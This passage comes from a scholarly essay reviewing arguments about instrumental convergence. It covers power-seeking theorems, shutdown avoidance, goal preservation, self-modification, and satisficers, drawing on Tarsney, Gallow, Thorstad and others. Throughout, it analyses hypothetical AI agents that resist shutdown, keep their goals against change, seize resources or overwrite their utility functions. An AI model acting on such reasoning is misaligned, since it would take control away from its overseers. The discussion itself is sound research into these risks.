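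Suppose nearly all agents are easily pleased, and each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the bad one. This distribution treats the outcomes symmetrically, and it also meets Tarsney's other conditions if the small remaining probability is spread over all other utility functions. A random agent will then almost certainly take the first branch. If nearly all agents are instead hard to please, a random agent will almost certainly take the second. A measure of power that scores one branch higher than the other would therefore give the wrong prediction under one of these distributions.

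A little algebra shows that the agent takes the first branch exactly when the average utility of the ten outcomes is more than six tenths of the way from the worst to the best. With independent uniform draws, this happens about 11% of the time, so someone confident that the draws are uniform could predict the second branch. But that prediction depends on the assumed shape of the utility function, and we can't infer whether the agent likes many outcomes or few from our ignorance about which ones it likes.

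### Near-absolute power

The theorem allows an important exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any expected-utility maximiser, even one that is easily pleased. Absolute power is an idealisation, but Tarsney points out that small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

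An agent that wants absolute power still has to compare it with what it already has. Suppose the agent can either accept an even lottery over the ten outcomes or bid for absolute power, where failure has a utility of 0. The hard-to-please agent expects a utility of 0.1 from the lottery, so it will make the bid if its chance of success is above 10%. The easily pleased agent expects 0.9, so it needs a chance above 90%.

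Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about one in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options. He also notes that one agent's power, in his sense, need not reduce anyone else's. If a group of friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Rivalry arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. He leaves the question of when seeking power implies disempowering others to later work.

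All of this assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes. Tarsney grants that an agent with a strong enough aversion to certain kinds of action might refuse power however useful it was, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that weak and strict convergence might survive, because if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. He may be right about the direction of the effect, but the effect will be small if the agent has strong preferences for or against the actions themselves. Those preferences will decide most of its choices, and the instrumental advantage of power will change a choice only when they are nearly balanced between the options.

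### What a world includes

Gallow allows for such feelings from the start. His desire functions give each whole world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. He samples them so that every world has the same expected value, each world's value is distributed symmetrically around that expectation, and the values of different worlds are independent. Some of his results also require all the values to come from the same normal distribution.

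Whether an agent can care about its own actions depends on how much detail the worlds include. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, two different acts could lead to the same world, because the description of the world omits something, such as which act the agent chose. In a grand-world decision, different acts never lead to the same world.

Suppose an agent has, for each world, an act that is certain to bring it about, plus one act whose result is uncertain. In the small-world version, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, since the agent can go straight to its favourite world. In the grand-world version it can be, because the agent might enjoy not knowing what will happen. Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right choice. If we want to know whether an agent that calculates digits of pi would stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms, we shouldn't rule out in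 advance that it would rather keep calculating.

This affects Tarsney's argument about survival, which assumes that a living agent can produce the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. If outcomes include whether the agent is alive, the two lotteries differ, and survival no longer makes available every lottery that death does. The options can then be compared only by relabelling outcomes, as in permuted inclusion, which in general guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the stronger position.

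Gallow's central result is that, for any two acts, randomly sampled desires are equally likely to favour either one. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of the values of the worlds, with weights that add up to zero. The values are independent and distributed symmetrically about the same average, so the difference is distributed symmetrically about zero. An agent with only two acts and no later decisions therefore has no tendency to favour either act, even if one would make it rich. Gallow finds some tendencies when there are more acts or later choices.

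### Three biases

Gallow calls an agent biased towards an act if, with n acts available, its probability of choosing that act is above 1/n. Such a bias can be very weak. He compares it to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

The agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. If σ is the standard deviation of the value of a single world, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

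σ × √(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + …)

where P(W) is the probability of world W given that act. An act with a certain result has a standard deviation of σ. One that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds has half of that, because a very good world and a very bad one tend to cancel out. Its expected utility is therefore usually middling, and a middling act is seldom the best one (or the worst). If an agent with normally distributed desires has two acts with certain results and one with four equally likely results, it picks the uncertain one about 28% of the time and each of the others about 36% of the time. Spreading the uncertain act over ever more worlds lowers its share only to 25%. Gallow proves that, in a grand-world decision with n acts, no act has a probability below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

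An agent with randomly chosen desires is also biased towards keeping them, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose the agent will choose between two prizes, a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it cares only about the prizes, then half the time it prefers b and has a reason to keep its desires. The other half of the time it is indifferent to changing them, so if it then picks at random, it keeps them 75% of the time overall. If it also cares about whether its desires change, it compares one world (changed desires and a) with the better of two others (unchanged desires and either a or b). When all the values come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

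Gallow also describes a decision where keeping one's desires is a mistake. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. It best achieves its present goal by repeatedly changing that goal.

Finally, the agent is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that on each of 20 days it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. It takes the first prize only if it wants that prize more than all the other 19, so it waits with probability 19/20. This probability is the same for a resolute agent, which picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and a sophisticated agent, which predicts what its future self will want to do and plans around that. Gallow finds the bias in both kinds of agent, though its size may differ between them in other decisions.

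### Why there is no general bias towards survival or resources

Gallow gives an example where the bias towards more choices conflicts with staying alive. The agent can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or it can play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans start with roulette. If we limit the game to two rounds, two of the three possible plans are risky, and a resolute agent with normally distributed desires chooses one of those two about 64% of the time.

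This seems perverse only if we assume that dying is bad for the agent. In Gallow's model, a desire function also ranks worlds in which the agent is dead, and we have no reason to expect it to rank them lower than the others. The agent could want something that happens after its death, or could want to die.

The example proves that a bias towards more choices isn't the same as a bias towards survival. But it works by giving the agent that plays safe no further choices, just like the agent that dies. In most real decisions, death removes far more choices than survival does, so the bias towards choices would usually favour staying alive. Gallow accepts that the two biases may overlap in particular decisions and denies only that they must.

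The biases conflict over resources and technology. New technology may allow more choices later, but its effects are hard to predict, and the agent is biased against leaving things to chance. Gallow says the biases also conflict over cognitive enhancement, because an agent doesn't know what it will choose once it is cleverer.

A commenter on a draft of the paper, posted at GreaterWrong, asked whether a bias against leaving things to chance would give the agent a reason to eliminate everyone else and so make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that the world might be predictable after such an attack, but the attack itself would not be, because its success would depend on how people responded. He added that agents tend to force decisions on one another, so an agent alone in the world might have fewer choices to make. He doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger. His reply is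 reasonable against an argument for disaster by default, but it leaves open how an agent that could predict people's response would behave.

### First steps and whole plans

The most probing criticism on GreaterWrong was about what the central result means for sequences of actions. The commenter agreed that random desires are as likely to favour one particular plan of a million small changes to the world as another that begins by improving technology and continues with 999,999 larger changes. But instrumental convergence is a claim about first steps. Nearly all of the best plans could still begin with "improve technology", because a huge number of different plans start that way and their chances add up.

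Earlier in the exchange, Gallow had said that more plans follow a first step that opens up more choices, but that such plans may also leave more to chance. He couldn't tell which bias would be stronger. To remove both, the commenter stipulated a world with no uncertainty, where improving technology changes the size of later actions but not their number. The commenter thought technology should still be attractive in this world because it gives the agent more control.

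Whether improving technology is attractive depends on how the agent's values for similar worlds are related. Suppose ten plans are available if the agent improves technology and ten if it doesn't, and each leads with certainty to a different world. If the values of all 20 worlds are independent, as Gallow assumes, each plan is equally likely to be the best, so the agent improves technology only half the time. Now suppose the ten plans without improved technology lead to nearly identical worlds, which the agent values equally. Those ten worlds then count as a single random draw of value against ten, so the agent improves technology with probability 10/11.

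Other commenters objected to the independence assumption because we would expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. The same objection applies to Tarsney's symmetry condition. It does not require independence, but it makes every reshuffling of utilities equally likely, so two worlds that differ only in the position of one paperclip are no more likely to have similar values than two worlds with nothing in common.

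It seems a strong objection. An agent that cares how many paperclips exist, or how warm a room is, gives similar values to worlds that are similar in that respect, and for such an agent the ability to make large changes is usually worth more than the ability to make small ones. But anyone who builds this into the distribution has to say which worlds count as similar, and to whom. That requires some knowledge of what the agent cares about, which random sampling was supposed to avoid. (One of the commenters who objected to independence preferred to use the distribution of goals that training actually produces, which is a separate question.)

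### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Tarsney's theorems don't cover it, since a random agent is certain that its utilities won't change. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

A critic of the paper simplifies one of its examples to illustrate the dispute. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has, because she works towards the goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second.

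The critic replies that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall, and pressing the button is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and agree that it would normally be irrational for her to deprive herself of means she will need tomorrow, for example by throwing away her brushes. But they think it is different when the means is the goal itself, because losing the goal, unlike losing the brushes, would not later leave her failing at something she still wanted to do.

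The critic answers that the agent is irrational because it doesn't take the necessary means, not because it then fails. This seems right if wanting to paint the wall blue includes caring now about whether it ends up blue. Southan thinks that a goal need not include this, and that an agent could treat a goal's failure as irrelevant to any future in which it no longer has that goal. He claims that an agent doesn't make a mistake merely by giving up a goal. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs.

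The dispute depends on the form of the agent's preferences, specifically which values it uses to judge the future. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day, and tonight it could switch to caring only about cakes and would then make 15 cakes a day.

- If it judges both days by its present values, keeping its goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10, so it keeps its goal.
- If it judges each day by the values it will have on that day, keeping its goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 25, so it switches.
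- If it wants only to avoid failing at any goal while it has that goal, it expects no failures either way and is indifferent.

The third rule comes closest to Southan's position. Under it, the agent is indifferent only because it counts failures. An agent that counted successes while it had the goal would get 20 by keeping the goal and 10 by giving it up.

Another commenter on the paper points out that an agent following a rule of the second kind would want to change its goal at once to whatever was easiest to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, it submits the command.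 After that, it no longer cares about chess, only about preventing anyone from changing the function back.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" means that the agent keeps acting on its original goal, whether or not that goal is good. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never changes its utility function. The later proof is more useful to a designer because it covers all optimal policies, which rules out an agent that behaves optimally and still modifies itself harmfully.

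The result assumes that the utility function ignores the modifications themselves. The agent cares about chess or paperclips, and neither likes nor dislikes a change in its goals in itself. This assumption makes the conclusion much firmer than Gallow's two times out of three, which allowed that the agent might like having its desires changed.

Omohundro and Bostrom had the first rule in mind. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) supports it by arguing that an agent considering a change of goals needs some criterion for deciding which is better, and that its present goal is the obvious candidate. Southan allows that AI systems may well judge the future in this way, but holds that instrumental rationality alone would not guarantee it. He seems to be right that the rule is a further assumption, though it is a natural one for anyone who already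 models the agent as maximising a fixed utility function over outcomes.

Even an agent that follows the first rule will sometimes change its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI, which orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser still judges its options only by how many paperclips they lead to, but it may obey if the penalty for refusing is severe enough.

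## Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Even if 99% of possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, a real AI system doesn't necessarily have a 99% chance of avoiding it. Almost no random string of machine code will sort a list of names, yet programmers routinely write sorting programs. We can infer from the rarity of such strings how selective a programmer must be, but not how likely the programmer is to succeed. To predict behaviour from a count of goals, we would also need to know how the agent acquired its goal and how strongly that goal favours one option over another.

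### How much power a catastrophe requires

Thorstad develops the point about strength by criticising a six-step argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Roughly, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways. Their power-seeking will scale up until humanity as a whole loses control, which will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps, about the difficulty of alignment and about power-seeking. If power helps with almost any goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to seek power, and misaligned agents will want power whatever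 their other goals.

The argument needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is much stronger than Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will probably pursue those things to some extent. Most people want to be paid, but hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because they would fail and partly because most people don't find the idea appealing.

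The theorems consider which option a goal favours but not by how much. In the eight-state world of Turner and colleagues, a reward function that rates Off at 0.50 and R1 at 0.51 counts towards the majority as much as one that rates them at 0 and 1. A modest aversion to harming people can therefore change the result when the agent can avoid shutdown only by doing so. Suppose this aversion subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward at every step after the harm. If rewards are drawn uniformly and the agent maximises average reward, the share of reward functions for which it avoids shutdown falls from about 76% to about 56%. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the share to about 27%.

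An aversion of fixed size offers little protection against a goal that can always yield more. If an agent assigns −1,000 to disempowering humanity and +1 to each planet it can fill with paperclips, 1,001 planets are enough to make disempowerment worthwhile, whereas no number would be enough if the total value of planets were capped at 500. Thorstad calls the first situation "rapid swamping" and distinguishes it from "catastrophic underweighting", where the agent barely minds human disempowerment in the first place. He would not be surprised if AI systems were misaligned in some way, such as caring slightly too much about humans drinking green tea, but he thinks that leading arguments move too quickly from flaws of this size to the extreme ones that a catastrophe requires.

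Thorstad also argues that the 2021 theorems support the wrong step in Carlsmith's argument. He thinks Turner and colleagues can most naturally conclude from them that an agent whose goals would lead it to disempower humanity will probably resist shutdown. This is a useful answer to anyone who says we could just turn such a system off, but it doesn't show that agents will have such goals. He seems right about where this claim fits in Carlsmith's argument, but the theorems themselves don't assume that the agent has a dangerous goal. Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance would be enough for catastrophe if an agent with a harmless-looking goal could stay on only by overpowering everyone who might switch it off. The argument still lacks a reason to think that agents would be in that position and would want to stay on badly enough to do this.

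### Dreamland

Shutdown did badly in the eight-state world because it was a single state. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. From any state in Dreamland, the agent can move to any other in one step or stay where it is. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The theorem that favoured going right over switching off now favours Dreamland over both rooms at every discount rate.

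How much this matters is easy to calculate when draws are uniform and the agent maximises average reward. The two rooms and the agent's abilities outside Dreamland are the same in every row below.

| What the agent enters when it gives up the rooms | Chance that entering is optimal |
|---|---|
| One state | 24% |
| 10 states, and the agent chooses among them | 76% |
| 100 states, and the agent chooses among them | 97% |
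| 100 states, and the agent drifts among them at random | just under 10% |
| 100 states that all carry the same reward | 24% |

Thorstad uses Dreamland to pose a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger they identified has an easy technical fix, because developers could give their systems a Dreamland and teach them about it. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, since one way of counting sheep is much like another. But then the agent's values for those states would move together, as in the last row of the table, and shutdown would be back at 24%. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but anyone who gives it rejects the assumption that every reshuffling of rewards is equally relevant, which the original case against shutdown relied on.

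A defender might accept the count but deny that anyone could build a large enough Dreamland. A closed network inside a computer is a small part of the world. An agent that stayed outside could gather resources and build an identical network, and could also do much else. This is a good answer to the practical proposal, at least for an agent that doesn't mind the time building takes. But it supports the counting argument only if the agent might care about the other things it could do outside, and we can't tell that from a list of states.

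### How finely to divide the world

This difficulty is old in probability theory. According to the principle of indifference, we should give equal probability to each possibility when we have no reason to favour any. If we know nothing about the colour of a ball, the chance that it is red seems to be 1/2 when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 when they are "red", "blue" and "green". The probability changes with how we list the possibilities, even though we know equally little in both cases.

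Lists of states raise the same problem. We can describe a switched-off robot as being in one state, or in a different one for each position of its arms, each level of charge in its battery, and so on. Adding detail doesn't always increase shutdown's share. In the table, splitting shutdown into 100 states raises its share to 97% if the agent chooses among them, but lowers it to just under 10% if chance moves the agent among them. The second figure is low because of the bias against leaving things to chance that Gallow described.

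Before counting goals, a modeller must decide which differences the agent can bring about and which it might care about. The first depends on the environment, but the second depends on the agent's goals, and modellers count goals because they don't know which ones the agent has.

The count isn't always arbitrary. Ordinary shutdown ends the agent's control, so under most natural descriptions of the world, a running agent has more options than one that has been shut down. Removing that advantage takes a specially built environment such as Dreamland, or a description that records what the agent "does" after shutdown. But even where we can be fairly confident that most goals favour staying on, we can't be as confident about the size of that majority. Figures such as one in four and one in 10¹⁹⁶ describe a model and are poor estimates of how often real agents would accept shutdown.

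### Giving simple goals more weight

Even with a fixed list of states, the result depends on how the goals are weighted. Suppose the agent can reach eight final states, including Off, and has one of eight possible goals, each assigning value to a different state and to no other. If the goals have equal weight, the chance that the agent wants to be off is 1/8.

If simpler goals are assumed to be more likely, the probability of each goal can depend on the language used to describe it. Suppose a goal's weight halves for every extra bit (binary digit) in its shortest description, and that the goal of being off takes two bits while each of the other seven goals takes five. The goal of being off then has a weight of 1/4 and the others have 1/32 each, so the chance that the agent wants to be off is 8/15, or about 53%. In a different language, one of the other goals might take two bits and the goal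 of being off might take five, which would reduce that chance to 1/15, or about 7%.

| Weighting | Chance that the agent wants to be off |
|---|---|
| All eight goals equal | 12.5% |
| Simplicity, with a short description for being off | 53% |
| Simplicity, with a short description for another state | 7% |

This is consistent with the theorem about orbits. Of all the ways to rearrange the weights in the second row, seven in eight give the largest weight to a state other than Off. But someone who thinks simpler goals are more likely has no reason to take those rearrangements seriously, because most of them give the largest weight to a goal that isn't simple.

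Weighting goals by simplicity could also help the thesis. Equal weighting gives nearly all the weight to goals with no pattern, while simplicity favours short rules such as "as many diamonds as possible". An agent with that goal could use almost any amount of matter, which is probably closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. However, "ten diamonds by noon" and "do nothing" are also short. The claim that most simple goals favour acquiring resources therefore doesn't follow from theorems about reshuffling, and needs an argument based on the simple goals themselves.

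### Whether the agent could easily have had another goal

Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so counting the other rewards it could have had doesn't show what it will do. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the states and the weights. He considers an agent in the eight-state world that gives a reward of 3 to Off, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to everything else. This agent switches itself off. There are 1,680 distinct ways to reshuffle its rewards. If it maximises average reward, switching off is the only best choice under 321 of them (19%), staying on is strictly better under 1,210 (72%), and the two tie under the rest.

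The figures would matter if the agent could easily have had one of the other 1,679 reward functions, perhaps through a slightly different design or training environment. In that case, we were lucky to get an agent that accepts shutdown and should expect to be less lucky with the next one. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to understand the worry, but denies that it follows from the mathematics.

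His analogy is a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. Suppose he has two more options, blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. But discovering that more crimes are available doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one, because the process that gave him his values, whatever it was, didn't assign numbers to acts at random.

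This seems correct as a criticism of the inference. Thorstad adds that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. This claim is weaker. We know roughly, from long experience, which upbringings produce robbers. Whether training shapes an AI system's goals as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's is an empirical question, which neither an analogy with a well-brought-up man nor a count of reshufflings can settle.

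In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint about what he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, so at most they show what would happen if those people used no judgement, which is a reason for them to use it. He also describes a "wise fool problem": the models assume agents are clever enough to defeat humanity, but represent them with tools from simple reinforcement learning, which leave little room for reflecting on reasons not to do so.

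This second complaint may not bother a defender much, because the theorems identify which action is best under a reward function, however the agent finds it. An agent with a rich inner life could still be choosing whatever maximises its reward. Thorstad's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation is a better point. There is good evidence that AI systems can reproduce human moral judgements, so anyone arguing for catastrophe can't assume that a superintelligence wouldn't understand that its actions were wrong, and has to explain why it wouldn't care. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence of moral understanding, but much weaker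 evidence of what a system would do with the power to act.

Counting plans instead of goals does not by itself predict behaviour either. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a post at GreaterWrong, argues that convergence in Bostrom's sense depends on the AI's "psychology", meaning anything that affects how the AI computes its next action. According to the post, the view that the danger lies in the space of possible plans itself, whatever the AI is like, confuses instrumental convergence with a separate idea, which it calls success-conditioned convergence. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 plans that would cure a disease begin with taking over a laboratory. An AI that picked a successful plan at random would almost certainly take one over. An AI that considered plans in the order a cautious biologist would think of them might reach the remaining plan first and stop there.

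### Ignorance, reliability and stakes

Defenders of the counting arguments can reply that they never meant to forecast the results of training. Tarsney's assumption that every reshuffling of utilities is equally likely represents what we know about an agent before we learn anything about how it was made. On this view, anyone who expects an AI system to accept shutdown is claiming to know something about its goals, and should give evidence for it.

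We can then use the count to work out how much evidence of safety we need. Suppose that one goal in 1,000 is safe. If training is 10,000 times more likely to produce any given safe goal than any given unsafe one, the probability that the trained system is safe is about 91%. If training is only 100 times more likely to do so, the probability is about 9%. A programmer writing a sorting program selects far more narrowly than this from the possible programs, so a low proportion of safe goals doesn't rule out a safe system, but it does mean that training must strongly favour safe goals.

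This is a sensible use of symmetry, but the starting figure of one in 1,000 depends on how we divide the states and weight the goals. A different choice could make it one in ten or one in a trillion. Symmetry often doesn't even determine which option an agent is more likely to choose, since Tarsney proved that no measure of power correctly predicts a random agent's choices under all symmetric distributions.

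A second reply is that designers must avoid the dangerous goals every time, because Carlsmith argues only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. If developers built 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of seeking power to a catastrophic degree, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. Systems built by similar methods would tend to fail together, which would lower this figure but also mean that a failure involved many systems at once. Dreamland has the same weakness as a safety measure, since it offers no protection from a developer who leaves it out.

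Thorstad answers that the difficulty of choosing a good reward function "must be argued for, not assumed". Such arguments exist, and the difficulty depends on what designers are trying to find. If they need a goal about the long-term future that stays good however hard a superintelligence pursues it, even minor flaws could be disastrous. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that designers can aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which is a more forgiving target. Such a system mainly needs to turn down opportunities to go rogue, and only in the situations it actually meets. Its reasons for doing so could be quite alien. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, but they can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

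This concession is unusually helpful because Carlsmith's own argument for catastrophe relies on instrumental convergence, but he limits it. A system that also has some long-term aims might look for the nearest plan that its scruples don't rule out. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case. Carlsmith thinks the approach is more promising for AI systems of intermediate ability, and that relying on strange motives to restrain systems smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous.

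The last reply is that the thesis can matter without being probable. In the original version, Carlsmith assesses each of the six steps assuming that the earlier ones hold, so their probabilities multiply. At 80% each, the chance of catastrophe is about 26%. At 50% each, it is about 1.6%. No aviation authority would license an airliner with a 1.6% chance of crashing. Someone can therefore accept all of Thorstad's criticisms of the theorems and still think that governments and companies should take expensive precautions.

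When the stakes are high, a 50% chance that a real system would seek power is important, but the orbit theorems don't establish that probability. They would still hold if the chance were one in a billion. Supporting the 50% figure requires evidence about how people will build and train AI systems.

### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds an earlier gap, in Bostrom's claim that resources are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers have long made similar claims. Kant, on one common reading, argued that anyone with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their aims, and so has reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls based his theory of justice partly on "primary goods", which rational people want whatever their idea of a good life. Sharadin observes that Bostrom uses the same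 kind of reasoning to reach a frightening conclusion, while these arguments reach reassuring ones.

Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument in two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goals a superintelligent agent might have. It follows that almost any such agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The first premise is widely accepted among philosophers, and Sharadin grants it. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes and wouldn't promote that goal. We can't tell whether the second premise is true until we know what "promotes" means.

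On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it than some alternative would, so the result depends on which alternative is used. Say an agent wants to know the millionth digit of pi by noon. It has a 95% chance of success if it starts calculating now, an 80% chance if it first seizes a data centre, and no chance if it does nothing. Seizing the data centre promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with calculating right away.

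Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* holds that an act promotes a desire only in contrast with some other act. The acts are compared by expected fit, which is how well the world fits the desire in each possible outcome, weighted by probability and summed. This account can differ from the probabilistic one when a goal can be met to different degrees. For example, an even chance of 200 paperclips or none gives a lower chance of having at least 90 than a guaranteed 90 does. But if fit increases in proportion to the number of paperclips, the gamble has the higher expected fit, at 100 against 90. Whether a risky bid for resources promotes "the goal of making paperclips" therefore depends on whether the goal is to reach a certain number or to make as many as possible.

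Sharadin argues that neither account supports the premise about extreme amounts of resources, and that accepting either one undermines the alarming conclusion. He acknowledges that finding a single goal that resources don't promote would not be enough to show this, because Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals and situations.

A defender could avoid the dispute by dropping the notion of promotion, as Tarsney and Turner et al. do, because an expected-utility maximiser just compares its complete options and takes the best. This legitimately avoids the objection, but it loses some of the appeal of Bostrom's version. The claim that resources are useful for almost any goal sounds plausible before anyone has said what goals are like, whereas the claim that acquiring resources has the highest expected utility needs a defence that specifies the utility functions, the alternatives and the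 weights. The conclusion of Sharadin's reconstruction is also weaker than it looks, since a reason to do something can be outweighed by a better reason to do something else, as Gallow's reason to become a billionaire can be.

### Whether the thesis is too vague to test

Arepo (2026) goes further than any of these critics. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on LessWrong in October, Arepo argues that writers have used the term so loosely that it may never have made meaningful predictions about the world, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo thinks that even on the most charitable reading, the thesis predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. Arepo recommends replacing it with something better grounded in evidence, and warns that scenarios derived from it may do harm by justifying warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

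"Incoherent" is too strong a word for the formal versions of instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines weak, strict and absolute convergence exactly and proves which kinds of power satisfy each. Benson-Tilsen and Soares state precisely when every optimal strategy strips a region of its resources. These results have a clear meaning, though some readers might find them unhelpful.

The complaint fits the informal versions of the thesis better. As Thorstad points out, several writers define the thesis as a claim about what would be useful to agents, then rely on it as a claim about what agents will do. This shift makes the thesis hard to refute. If an AI system seizes resources, that confirms the thesis, and if it doesn't, a defender can say that resources would still have been useful. Defenders can avoid this problem by stating in advance which kind of agent will go how far, and when facing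 which decision. For example, experiments could refute the claim that agents trained on long tasks and rewarded only for results will usually disable an off switch that would keep them from achieving the result.

Arepo also argues that sweeping predictions made before there is any evidence have seldom come true, and that instrumental convergence is one of them. This argument has some force, and Gallow likewise thinks that the dangers of AI are hard to identify by reasoning alone. But the argument is itself a count, and its result depends on which predictions one counts. Grand predictions about future technology have a poor record, but instrumental convergence can also be grouped with predictions about what people or firms will do given their incentives, which have a rather better one. An example is the economists' prediction that a cap on rents will make flats harder to find.

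## Satisficers and agents that learn their goals

The orbit theorems describe agents that find the best option under a given reward function. Real AI systems often settle for options that are good but not optimal, and any goals they have come from a training process that nobody fully controls. Turner and colleagues left learned behaviour for later work, and two papers have since tried to extend the results to it.

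### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option above a threshold and does not look for the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that this lower standard does not remove the tendency to avoid shutdown, at least in a satisficer that chooses at random among all the acceptable outcomes. This weakens the case for satisficing as a way to make agents less dangerous, which is that an agent that needs only 100 paperclips seems to have no reason to seize the planet.

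Suppose an agent can bring about any of four outcomes. One is Off, and the other three (A, B and C) require it to stay on. Its utility function gives the four outcomes the values 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, so there are 24 possible utility functions. The agent picks at random among the outcomes whose value reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Acceptable outcomes | Functions that make Off likelier | Functions that make both equally likely | Functions that make staying on likelier | Average chance of Off |
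|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 25% |

With a threshold of 8, only the best outcome is acceptable, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to choose its favourite outcome, even when that outcome is shutdown. At a threshold of 2, an agent that values Off at 10 still stays on two times out of three, because two of the other outcomes are also good enough. The average chance of shutdown is one in four whatever the threshold, because the rule treats the outcomes alike and three of the four require staying on.

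The result depends heavily on the agent choosing at random among acceptable outcomes. Suppose it instead considers the outcomes in a fixed order, starting with Off, and takes the first acceptable one. This agent is also a satisficer in the ordinary sense. It switches itself off under 12 of the 24 utility functions at a threshold of 5, and under 18 at a threshold of 2, so it accepts shutdown more readily when its threshold is lower. Whether satisficing helps therefore depends on which outcome the agent considers first.

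It also matters that the agent picks outcomes rather than button presses. Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, points out that a Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon dies. But a player who picks a final screen at random and steers towards it will usually have to survive the first level to get there.

### Rules that a change of goal can redirect

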